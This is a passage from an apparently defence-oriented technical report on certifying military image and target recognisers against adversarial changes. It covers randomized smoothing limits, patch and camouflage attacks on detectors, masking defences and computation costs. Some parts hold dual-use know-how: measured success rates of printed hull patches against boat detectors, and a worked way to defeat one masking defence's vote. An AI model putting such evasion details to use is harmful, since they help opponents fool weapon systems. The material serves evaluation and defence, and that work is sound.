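Cullen and colleagues also point out that a radius of 2 around an image may contain every other image in the data set, or none of them. A developer could make the radius easier to interpret by reporting the distance from each test image to the nearest one with a different label. A radius of 2 around an image of a tank means more if the nearest image of a truck is at a distance of 5 than if it is at 50.

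Smoothing runs into difficulty long before it reaches this limit. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, so a radius of 22 requires $\sigma$ of at least 5.8. Noise that strong typically shifts each pixel value by almost six times the full range from black to white.

### What noise can achieve in high dimensions

Much research on adversarial perturbations assumes an opponent who can change every pixel value by up to 8 or 16 grey levels. On a 224-by-224 image, these changes have ℓ2 norms of up to 12 and 24. In February 2020, three groups examined whether another noise distribution could certify robustness to such changes better than Gaussian noise does.

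Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, built their proof on a classifier much like the brightness example in the preceding section, which decides by the sum of all the pixel values. The proof has three steps:

1. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ values gives the sum a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, the sum follows a bell curve almost regardless of the distribution that produced the noise.
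2. An opponent who raises every value by $\epsilon$ shifts the sum by $\epsilon d$.
3. The shift matches the spread of the noise when $\epsilon$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, which is enough to overturn the vote.

A cleverer distribution gains little, because adding up so many values removes most of the differences between distributions. For the ℓ∞ distance, the exact limit on the radius that vote shares can certify is

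$$\epsilon \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, 90 per cent of votes for "tank" and 10 per cent for "truck", the limit is 0.73 of a grey level. Gaussian noise achieves 0.42, so other independent noise could improve on it by at most three quarters. Uniform noise of the same strength has a limit of only 0.003 of a grey level.

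In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) calculate how much noise a certificate needs, even if the noise in different pixels is not independent. For a guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier, the clouds of noisy images around the original and the changed picture must overlap heavily. An ℓ∞ opponent can move the picture a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ in at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular directions, and the noise has to be wide in all of them, so the variance needed per value grows in proportion to $d$. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

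How much these theorems rule out at a realistic image size depends on their constants. Suppose a developer wants to certify changes of 8 grey levels in a 224 by 224 pixel image whenever "tank" leads by 75 per cent of the votes to 25. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise needs a $\sigma$ of about 18. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, any independent noise needs at least 8.6, which would hide the picture. Blum and colleagues' bound for arbitrary noise is only about 0.6, a strength that developers already use. Their theorem becomes decisive only for much larger images, so the limit for independent noise is more useful at this size.

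Yang and colleagues proved the most general limit, which holds even if the noise varies from one image to another. They assumed that, after smoothing, some classifier can still distinguish any two images at least 1 apart. Under this condition, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the ℓ2 radius cannot grow with the size of the image.

The condition, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is stricter than it sounds for the ℓ∞ distance, because changing a single value from black to white is enough to put two images a distance of 1 apart. A target recogniser does not need to tell such images apart. A developer who gives up single-pixel detail can use stronger noise and certify larger radii, as Cohen and colleagues argued for high-resolution pictures. This helps much less with a vehicle that occupies a few dozen pixels, where single pixels matter, than with one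 that fills the frame.

All three results concern certificates that use only the vote shares. Yang and colleagues suggested gathering more information about the base classifier, which an existing algorithm already did, but 100 times more slowly. They also noted that their limit applies to two-way decisions, so a method that made full use of the votes for many labels might avoid it.

Researchers have since tried several routes:

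- Double sampling randomized smoothing takes a second set of noisy copies from a truncated distribution and uses both vote shares. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), its inventors proved that it can certify ℓ2 radii that grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. That is the growth needed to keep up with a uniform brightening. A growth rate does not fix the radius at any particular image size, however.
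- Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller ones and smooth each separately. (Sun and colleagues' method has the same name but is unrelated.) They state that the upper bound on smoothing's ℓ2 radius falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and that theirs falls as $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{n}$, where the two small images have $m$ and $n$ values. With an even split this is 2.8 times larger, but it falls just as fast as images grow.
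- A method by Lyu and colleagues from 2024 targets the ℓ∞ distance directly by dividing a fixed noise budget between two stages. Sun and colleagues note that it does not carry over to ℓ2.

None of these has displaced the 2019 formula for large photographs.

### What opponents do to the picture

An adversary can use paint and netting without access to the weapon. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, warns that camouflage, concealment and deception can still be used against a system with strong cyber defences. It also finds that the benchmark data sets in most research are inadequate for simulating operational attacks. An authority should therefore give more weight to tests on military imagery.

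One such test concerns uncrewed boats. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) measured how often a patch on the hull, restricted to colours that a printer can produce, hid a boat from a camera-based detector. The miss rates depended on how much the designers of the patch knew about the detector:

| Detector and access | Boats missed because of the patch |
|---|---|
| Small YOLO detector, full access | 18% (6 of 33) |
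| Large YOLO detector, full access | 23% (8 of 35) |
| Partial access | 18–29% |
| Transformer detector held out from the patch's design | 5–8% |
| No access to the detector's internals | at most 16.7% |

The patch never made a detector from the widely used YOLO family label a hostile boat as harmless. A patch that covered a noticeable part of the picture would be far outside any usual ℓ2 radius, yet this one failed on about three-quarters of the boats or more. Physical deception is therefore harder than the gap between certified radii and physical changes might suggest.

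The samples are too small for precise conclusions. Six misses in 33 images are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 35 per cent. If a detector relabels none of 35 boats, the true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent. An authority worried about a bus that resembles a tank, or a warship that passes for a fishing boat, would need several hundred images to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points at the most severe setting, about as much as the patch did alone. At high severity, a change of scale, rotation, motion blur or a low camera angle caused the detector to miss some boats that carried no patch. A tester therefore has to run every condition with and without the patch to avoid blaming the patch for misses that the conditions caused.

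The study assumes that the boat's defended side also has a radar. When the patch hides a hostile craft from the camera, the radar still tracks it, and a simple check flags the track because it has no matching camera detection. The patch's failure to change labels therefore matters more, because the check would miss a craft that the camera detected but labeled harmless.

Evidence on targets seen from the air supports the same conclusion but includes fewer numbers. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for designing camouflage clothing meant to hide people from drones as distance and viewing angle change, while also blending into the surroundings. It reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors. Because the results concern people, who occupy fewer pixels than vehicles, an authority could not apply them to tanks without a new test.

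*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites earlier work on vehicles and aircraft that tried changes including patches that resemble rust, camouflage that covers a whole vehicle, and patterns in the background. Background patterns would fall outside a threat model that permits changes only on the target. The patches and camouflage alter anything from a small area to every visible surface, so no single ℓ2 size can represent them.

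In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres lying across the wings of parked Russian bombers. Outside observers have explained the tyres both as protection against small drones and as a way to confuse seekers that compare their camera's view with stored images. The pictures don't show which explanation is right, or whether the tyres worked. If an aircraft occupies 5,000 pixels and the tyres darken a fifth of them by 0.4 in each of three colour channels, the change has an ℓ2 size of $0.4 \times \sqrt{3{,}000}$, or about 22.

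The arithmetic also carries over to infrared cameras, which record one value per pixel, so a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 values. If a vehicle of 60 by 30 pixels cools so that its brightness falls by 0.3 of the scale, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 13. An enemy can cause this by switching off the engine and waiting. For radar, the size of a change depends on how the developer scales the data. Some developers store the strength of the returning signal directly and others store its logarithm, so the same decoy can have a very different size in each. A radius for a radar recogniser cannot be interpreted unless the submission states the scaling.

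DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER for attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. SABER could supply the larger trials that this evidence lacks.

### What small radii are good for

Small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certified radii are relevant to an opponent who alters the image after the camera has recorded it. The National Academies consider cyber access the most likely route to an AI component, and an intruder could use a drone's video link, for example, to change every pixel slightly. An intruder who wants to avoid a human operator's notice has a reason to keep the changes small.

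This case has two weaknesses. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that current certificates are often too small to rule out changes that nobody could see, and a radius of 3 covers a change of less than two grey levels per pixel when it is spread over the whole picture. An intruder with full control of the link could also replace the whole frame if nobody is watching the video. Cryptographic authentication detects any alteration in transit, so it deals with both problems, and at a much lower cost. The National Academies recommend that the Pentagon's zero-trust strategy, which requires every user, device and data source to prove its identity, be extended to all the Air Force's AI-enabled systems. A certificate is useful here as a backup in case the authentication fails.

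There is also disagreement over how realistic such attacks are. The National Academies find that existing research mostly assumes unimpeded access to the model, which attackers are unlikely to have because fielded Air Force systems are protected. They also warn that an attack designed on an accessible model may work on the protected one. The boat study supports both points, since the patch also worked on a detector its designers had not used, but the miss rate fell to between 5 and 8 per cent.

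Certified radii can also be used to judge the effect of sensor noise. The National Academies warn that a little extra noise, possibly invisible to the eye, can confuse a recogniser. Noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels has an ℓ2 size of about 3, so a certificate with a radius of 1 does not strictly cover it. But random noise has hardly any component in the harmful direction, and a smoothed classifier already adds far more noise of its own. At $\sigma = 0.5$, or 127.5 grey levels, two further levels of independent noise raise the total to only 127.52, so the vote shares barely change. A deterministic certificate for changes of one grey level gives less assurance, because noise of two grey levels changes most pixel values by more than the certificate allows.

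A developer can use small radii as a sign of brittleness. If the certified radius is typically 1.5 for tanks seen from the side and 0.2 for tanks seen from above, the views from above deserve more attack testing and perhaps more training data. This would help testers find the weak regions that the Department of Defense wants them to locate. The comparison is fair only within one recogniser, with the same $\sigma$ and number of noisy copies.

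The theorems do not establish whether small radii also predict which vehicles a patch can hide. A programme could find out by measuring the certified radius on clean images of its targets and then recording which of those targets a physical patch hides. If the two were strongly correlated, the radius would be a cheap guide to where to run expensive field trials. Testers should keep the list of images with small radii away from anyone without trusted access to the model. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the radii can use them to search more efficiently for an image that changes the label.

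## Certificates for patches, geometric changes and object detectors

Paint and netting lie far outside the usual ℓ2 radii because the ℓ2 distance grows with every altered pixel. A patch certificate has a different threat model, in which the opponent can put anything inside a region of stated size, anywhere in the image, but cannot change the pixels outside it. Most researchers assume one square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, which is 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

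The physical size of such a patch depends on how much of the crop the vehicle fills. If a tank fills half of the crop that the recogniser receives, a patch covering 2 per cent of the crop covers 4 per cent of the tank. On a flank 7 metres long and 2.4 metres high, that is a panel about 80 centimetres square. The threat model includes a printed panel of this size, but not a net over the whole tank.

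### Two rounds of masking

If the defender knew where the patch was, the software could blank out that area and label the rest of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieves much the same without needing the location, by blanking out different areas in turn and comparing the resulting labels.

The masks must be so large and so close together that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. For a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions along each side of the picture, the paper's formula gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels that start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks. The software then labels a picture in up to three steps:

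1. Run the recogniser on 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label and take each copy that received a different one. Add each of the 36 masks to that copy as a second mask. If all 36 results match the copy's own label, return it.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

To certify a labelled test photograph, the developer applies every pair of masks to it, including each mask paired with itself, for a total of 666 combinations. If the recogniser labels all of them correctly, no patch within the threat model can change the system's answer.

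Suppose a photograph of a tank passes this test and an opponent then adds a patch. At least one mask hides the patch completely. With that mask in place, the altered photograph is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the recogniser returns "tank". This rules out a wrong answer at every step:

- **Step 1.** The 36 copies cannot all agree on "truck", because the copy whose mask hides the patch gets "tank".
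- **Step 2.** Suppose the patch is still visible in a copy labelled "truck". One of the second masks hides it, which leaves the clean photograph under two masks, and the recogniser returns "tank". The 36 results disagree, so the software discards the copy.
- **Step 3.** If "truck" is the majority label, the copy whose mask hides the patch is in the minority and goes through step 2. All its second-round images are clean photographs under two masks, so all 36 results are "tank", and the software returns "tank" without reaching step 3.

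The proof holds for any patch content, even if the opponent fully knows the network and the defence. It uses no random sampling, so it has no failure probability $\alpha$. A government evaluator can repeat the test without the network's weights.

The test is hard to pass when the target is small, because two neighbouring 64-pixel masks can completely hide a vehicle of 60 by 30 pixels. The recogniser would have to infer "tank" from the surrounding field. The published figures come from ImageNet, where the main object is usually much larger. An authority should therefore ask how many pixels the targets occupied in the developer's certified images.

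### Votes over strips of the image

Derandomized smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, provides another kind of patch certificate. The classifier labels one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest hidden, and each result counts as a vote for the image's label. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 such strips, one starting at each column, and strips that run past the edge wrap around to the other side.

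A patch can influence only the strips it touches. With strips 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ strips. In the worst case, the votes from all 50 strips move from the leading label to the runner-up, and each shrinks the lead by two. The label is certified if its lead is greater than 100 votes. A count of 150 for "tank" and 40 for "truck" meets this condition, but 140 against 45 does not. The result is exact because the software counts every strip.

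The base classifier has to recognise an object from a small part of it. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers do this much better than convolutional networks. A transformer cuts the image into small tiles and can drop the blank ones, and its attention layers connect all the visible tiles from the start. A convolutional network processes the blank areas too and combines distant parts of the image only gradually. With the same strips and a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, the transformer had 38.3 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 28.1 per cent for a convolutional network of similar size. The same counting argument works with square blocks instead of strips.

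Strips have a practical advantage over masks: the developer can compare the same votes with the threshold for any patch size, so the size doesn't have to be chosen before running the system. For a 16-pixel patch, the lead must be more than 68 votes.

### Certified accuracy for a 2 per cent patch

The table compares ImageNet results for one square patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The newest figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The highest figure in the table, reported in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is for a 2023 method that trains the recogniser on pictures with damaging masks.

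| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-round masking with 2023 training (cited by Lyu and colleagues) | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues) | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE (run by Zhou and colleagues) | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| VOT, votes over strips (run by Zhou and colleagues) | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| MRCert (Zhou and colleagues) | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| Strips with a vision transformer (Salman and colleagues) | 69.3 | 38.3 |

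Masking has a clear advantage. PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy is less than one percentage point below the 84.8 per cent of its undefended network. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) moves the masking from the picture to the network's internal features to save computation. Its lower figure here is for a version whose early features each depend on only a small part of the picture, and the paper reports that its most robust version matches the best defences.

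Lyu and colleagues claim a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent with a single round of masking. An authority should not rely on this number, because their theorems prove how many masks will hide any patch at least $k$ times but not that the subsequent vote picks the right label. According to the paper, when the labels disagree, the software returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, and otherwise the majority label.

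An opponent seems able to defeat this rule. Suppose that 6 of 100 masks hide the patch and yield "tank", while the patch influences the other 94 results. If 93 of those are "truck" and one is "tank", "tank" has seven votes instead of the required six, so the software falls back on the majority and returns "truck".

### Larger patches, several patches and unknown sizes

A masking certificate covers every patch up to the assumed size and gives no guarantee above it. With the 64-pixel masks described above, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 does not fit under any single mask, so the proof does not apply. Overestimating the size is much safer. If the programme assumes a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, four times the area of a 32 by 32 patch, PatchCleanser still certifies 46.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures against every square patch up to that size. At 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the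 picture, certified accuracy is 20.5 per cent, although ordinary accuracy remains above 80 per cent.

The shape of the patch also matters, since an opponent might use a long strip of tape. Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes to defend against every rectangle that covers at most 1 per cent of the picture, from a line one pixel wide to a square of 22 by 22. On the same 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2 per cent against a square patch, but 49.8 per cent against any of these rectangles.

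Dividing the same area among several patches also helps the opponent. Certified accuracy was 63.2 per cent against one patch of 2 per cent, but 45.8 per cent against two patches of 1 per cent each. To hide two patches, the software has to apply masks in pairs, and the certificate requires the right label under every combination of two pairs. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT certified any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. A crew that can fix one printed panel to a vehicle can fix two, so a one-patch certificate needs an explanation of why the opponent would use only one.

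Some defences guarantee only that the system will either return the right label or raise an alert. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports this weaker guarantee for 70.1 per cent of ImageNet images with a vision transformer and 73.6 per cent with a convolutional network, for a 2 per cent patch. The opponent can trigger alerts at will, with the same consequences as forced abstention in randomized smoothing.

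Two other variants suit systems that support an operator. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies a list of the recogniser's top few labels instead of a single label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to pictures with several labels, such as one showing both a truck and a bus.

### Pictures that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates describe clean test photographs, but a fielded weapon receives a single frame that may already contain a patch. Its software could still try every pair of masks and treat agreement between the labels as a certificate for that frame. Zhou and colleagues prove that this can never certify a picture whose patch fools the recogniser. If a patch makes a tank look like a truck to the recogniser, the unmasked picture gets "truck" and the copy with the patch masked gets "tank", so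 the labels cannot all agree.

Their own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks. If two masks reveal a disagreement, the software looks for a single mask after which further masks no longer change the label. The extra masks are needed because the picture may already contain one real patch, and the certificate must also withstand another. In tests on 500 photographs altered by an attack, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate on 35.1 per cent of the successfully attacked pictures when the patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, and on 24.8 per cent at 32 by 32, while PatchCURE certified none.

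The guaranteed figure for the larger patch is lower, at 15.6 per cent of ImageNet images. For these images, MRCert is guaranteed to certify both the clean image and every patched version of it.

A certificate on a live frame is more useful in a weapon than a test statistic, but it assumes that the frame is clean or contains at most one patch of a specified size, which nobody can check from the frame. It also guarantees only the label that the clean frame would have received, which may be wrong.

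### Brightness, blur and rotation

Many physical changes affect the whole picture but have few degrees of freedom. Dimming the light, for example, changes every pixel but can be described by one number. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, explains that such changes are too large in ℓp terms for the usual certificates to cover. His thesis presents transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), which adds random noise to the number that describes the change instead of to the pixels.

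To certify a label against brightness changes, the software makes many copies of the picture, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount and takes the majority vote. The smoothing theorem then applies along a single dimension, with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ measured as a change in brightness. If $\sigma = 0.3$ and 92 per cent of the copies receive the label "tank" ($p_A = 0.92$), the certificate covers every shift up to 0.42, or 42 per cent of the range from black to white. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of 70.0 per cent on ImageNet for any brightness change within ±40 per cent.

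The argument works because two brightness shifts in a row equal a single shift. Gaussian blur works similarly, since the variances of successive blurs add up, but the random blur must be one-sided because no camera can apply a negative blur. Real light does not always follow these rules. If the sun overexposes part of the image, the camera records pure white there, and no later shift can restore the lost detail. A shadow across half a vehicle also breaks the rules because it does not shift brightness uniformly.

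Rotation and scaling need more care because the rotated pixels do not line up with the original grid. The software calculates each new pixel value as a weighted average of its neighbours, and so loses some detail each time. A row of five pixels shows the effect:

| Operation | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Shift right by half a pixel | 0, 0, 50, 50, 0 |
| Shift right by another half | 0, 0, 25, 50, 25 |
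| Shift the original by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 100, 0 |

Two rotations of 5 degrees do not give the same picture as one of 10 degrees, just as two half-pixel shifts do not equal one whole-pixel shift, so smoothing over the angle alone does not give a certificate. TSS instead rotates the picture to a dense series of angles and certifies an ordinary ℓ2 radius around each version. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the picture can change, in ℓ2 distance, between one sampled angle and the next. If the certified radius is larger than this limit at every sampled angle, the certificate covers all the angles in between.

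This is a good use for small ℓ2 radii. With 6,000 angles between −30 and 30 degrees, neighbouring angles differ by 0.01 degrees, and even a corner pixel moves only about 0.03 of a pixel between them. The tester has to split the failure probability $\alpha$ among the 6,000 certificates, since all must hold together. Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues introduced TSS in 2021 and reported 30.4 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30 degrees, less than half the figure for brightness.

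Mislav Balunović and colleagues published DeepG, a deterministic alternative, in 2019. For each pixel, it finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's value over a small range of angles and another that stays above it. DeepG fits these lines to a sample of angles, then moves them apart enough to cover the interpolated values between the samples. A verifier that uses linear bounds then checks whether any angle in the range can change the label.

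DeepG's linear bounds on pixel values preserve the connection between pixels, much as linear bounds do inside a network. With plain intervals, the verifier would also have to consider pictures in which one part had turned by 5 degrees and another had not turned at all. DeepG can certify only networks that the verifier can handle.

Rotating a picture corresponds to a camera rolling about its line of sight. When a camera changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view, such as the far side of a tank. A certificate for this kind of movement therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues used such models in 2022 to certify about 80 per cent accuracy in indoor scenes for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres along the viewing direction, a distance that a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in five thousandths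 of a second.

### What counts as a certified detection

Most weapons have to find the target before they can label it. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An opponent can make it miss an object, report one that does not exist, attach the wrong label, or shift a box so that the weapon aims at the wrong spot. Developers of certified detectors have mostly worked on missed objects.

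For the position of a box, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed median smoothing in 2020. A coordinate is a number, so noisy copies cannot vote on it as they do on a label. The software instead takes the median coordinate over all the copies. If an opponent makes a change of ℓ2 size $\epsilon$, the median must stay between two percentiles of the original results:

$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$$

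This follows from the bound on vote shares. Suppose $\epsilon = \sigma$ and the left edge of a box lies at or before pixel 109 in 84 per cent of the noisy copies. The opponent's change can reduce that share to no less than 50 per cent, so the median remains at or before pixel 109. If 16 per cent of the copies place the edge at or before pixel 98, then by the same argument the median cannot fall below 98.

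For small vehicles, such shifts can make a detection fail even when they are only a few pixels. Testers often count a detection as correct if the detected box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. For a box of 60 by 30 pixels, moving every edge inward by 5 pixels leaves an overlap of 56 per cent, but moving them by 6 pixels leaves 48 per cent and the detection fails.

Noise also makes the detector miss vehicles in some copies. The software has to match boxes across copies and treat a missing box as infinitely far away. In the example, if the vehicle is missed in more than 16 per cent of the copies, the upper limit becomes infinite and the box has no certificate. Like ordinary smoothing, median smoothing certifies only small ℓ2 radii, so it does not cover painted vehicles.

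Patch certificates for detectors usually report certified recall, the share of real objects that no permitted patch can hide. *DetectorGuard* (2021) achieved 28.6 per cent on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, when the patch was far from the object. That is less than half of PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent for classification, even though the conditions were easier. The calculation assumed a detector that finds every object when there is no attack, and the figure does not cover patches on the object itself, such as one on a vehicle. Results vary widely by object class, and certified recall for dogs was about 60 per cent with the patch close by.

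*ObjectSeeker* (2022) defends detectors by masking parts of the image, and counts an object as certified if, for every permitted patch, some detection still overlaps the object sufficiently. The defence can run without knowing the patch's size or shape, but calculating the certificate requires both. In its tests, a "far" patch is more than 10 per cent of the picture's height or width away from the object. An army is at least as likely to paint a patch on its vehicles as on the ground beside them, so an authority should ask for the certified recall with the patch on the target.

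*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that two defences without proofs, PAD and NutNet, kept average precision above 80 per cent with one, two or three patches. Average precision is high only if a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. The certified methods scored lower, and the computation needed by one of them, ObjectSeeker, grew exponentially with the number of patches. These scores come from a single attack method, T-SEA. Two early patch defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them, as Xiang and colleagues recount. PAD and NutNet may be the better choice against today's opponents, but they don't give a lower bound on performance as the certified methods do.

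Certified recall does not cover falsely detected objects or wrong labels, so it does not address Senator Gallego's concern about American weapons striking civilians. A developer could run PatchCleanser on the crop inside each detected box to protect the label. The proof would hold only if the patch did not move the box, so the developer would also need a guarantee for the detector.

### Lidar, infrared and radar

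Lidar measures distances with a laser and returns a list of points in space. Software rotates the scene by calculating new coordinates for each point, without a pixel grid, so there is no interpolation error. Two rotations about the same axis add up exactly, so smoothing over the angle works directly. Li's thesis extends transformation-specific smoothing to such point clouds. Wenda Chu, Linyi Li and Bo Li reported in 2022 that their version raised certified accuracy from 20.3 to 83.8 per cent for twists of up to 20 degrees about the vertical axis. The tests used point clouds of single objects, which are much cleaner than a lidar scan of a vehicle in a wood. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who adds points with a decoy or removes them with a material that absorbs laser light.

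Literature searches found no certified accuracy for target recognition in infrared or radar images. PatchCleanser's proof would apply unchanged to infrared images, since it assumes nothing about what the pixels measure. A certificate for uniform brightness changes would be less useful, because a tank with its engine off cools unevenly while the background temperature changes with the weather.

Radar images fit these threat models poorly. When a vehicle turns, the radar receives reflections from different surfaces, and the pattern of bright points can change completely, which rotating the old image does not reproduce. A metal reflector on the hull can also produce a bright streak that extends well beyond it, so its effect may not fit inside a patch of fixed size. Certifying a radar recogniser against image rotation or small patches does not cover these effects.

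### Combined changes, decoys and unfamiliar objects

On a battlefield, light, viewpoint and material change together. Weber's thesis includes certificates for some combinations, such as blur with brightness, contrast and translation, or rotation with brightness and a small ℓ2 change. But the tester has to sample some changes, such as rotation, and combining several of these quickly becomes impractical. If 6,000 angles are enough for rotation, adding 1,000 scales requires six million certificates for each picture.

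Glossy paint raises a more basic difficulty. Its appearance depends on the shape of the hull and the positions of the sun and the camera, so no simple formula turns one photograph of it into another. A developer could calculate the changes with rendering software, but the proof would apply to rendered pictures, and the authority would have to accredit the renderer as an accurate model of the world.

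A decoy can fool a recogniser without violating any of these certificates. A good inflatable tank looks like a tank, so the recogniser labels it "tank" in a clean picture, and a certificate proves that a patch or a change in brightness will not alter that label. To reject the decoy, the weapon needs other evidence, such as whether there is heat from an engine or a radar return from thick steel.

Certified accuracy is also weak evidence of how a recogniser will perform on objects unlike any in its training data. If crews weld sheet-metal roofs onto their tanks after the developer has assembled the test set, the developer has no labelled photograph to start a proof from. The recogniser will still give the roofed tank one of its existing labels. If that label is "truck" under every mask, MRCert will certify "truck", because its guarantee covers patches and not unfamiliar vehicles.

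## What certification costs in computation

Certification can add computation both in the accreditation campaign, where the developer certifies thousands of test images, and in the field, where the weapon has to label each frame with its onboard computer. Randomized smoothing is practical in a campaign but may be too slow for the weapon. A deterministic certificate adds no computation in the field, because the weapon still runs the network once per image, but the proofs may take too long to compute for a network of useful size.

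### The accreditation campaign

To certify one image, a tester usually runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of it. Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics processor (GPU). Park and colleagues calculate from this that certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. In their 2026 comparison, Lin and colleagues still measured 123.5 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing, despite newer hardware.

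A campaign for a target recogniser might cover 20,000 frames at three noise levels. Testing 100,000 noisy copies of each frame at each level would take 6 billion passes, where a pass is one run of the network on one image. At 2,000 passes a second per GPU, that is about 830 GPU-hours. The copies don't depend on one another, so the tester can divide them among any number of machines, as Cullen and colleagues point out, and 100 GPUs would finish in under nine hours. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, renting them would cost about 2,500 dollars, which is small for a weapons programme. If the imagery is classified, the programme would have to find GPUs in facilities cleared to hold it.

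The tester has to repeat all this after every retraining, because the votes apply only to the weights that produced them. If the developer retrains a recogniser every month, certifying it would take about 10,000 GPU-hours a year. Lin and colleagues cite a method that speeds up recertification when a developer only post-processes a finished network, but retraining on new data still requires new votes.

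Many campaigns could be smaller. Certifying 500 images in each of ten conditions, at one noise level, takes about 70 GPU-hours. Patch certificates take far less computation. PatchCleanser's test needs 666 passes per image, so 20,000 frames would take one GPU less than two hours.

### How the cost grows with the radius

The number of copies limits the radius, so a developer who wants a larger radius at the same noise level has to pay for more copies. Even in the best case, when every copy receives the same label, certifying a radius $r$ takes

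$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \Phi(r/\sigma)}$$

copies. The table applies this formula with $\alpha = 0.001$ and 2,000 passes a second.

| Radius | Copies, all with the same label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2σ | 300 | 0.15 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,100 | 2.6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 3.3 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 41 days |

The number of noisy copies needed grows this steeply because a radius of 5σ requires proof that fewer than 3 in 10 million copies would get a different label, and a tester can't establish such a small share without drawing millions of them. Any copy that does get a different label increases the number needed. At 4σ, one such copy increases it by about a third, to 290,000.

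In practice, more computation extends the certified radius only to about 4σ. Beyond that, the developer has to use stronger noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Certifying a radius of 2 takes 218,000 noisy copies, all given the same label, at $\sigma = 0.5$, but only 300 at $\sigma = 1$.

### Each decision in the field

A fielded weapon needs fewer votes than certification does, but enough to show a clear lead. At $\alpha = 0.001$, Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm can't return a label with fewer than 11 votes, and 11 votes must be unanimous. If 36 votes are split between two labels, at least 29 must agree.

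Those numbers are enough for easy frames, but not for frames in which an opponent has narrowed the top label's lead. Suppose the developer has certified that "tank" keeps at least 60 per cent of the votes under any permitted change. To return a label nine times out of ten with 60 per cent of the votes, the weapon needs about 500 votes per frame, which is 15,000 passes a second at 30 frames a second.

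Lin and colleagues timed ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies on two small computers. Dividing the copies by the time gives passes per second, and dividing that by 30 gives the votes available for each video frame.

| Computer and network | Seconds for 100,000 copies | Passes per second | Votes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 | 1,090 | 36 |
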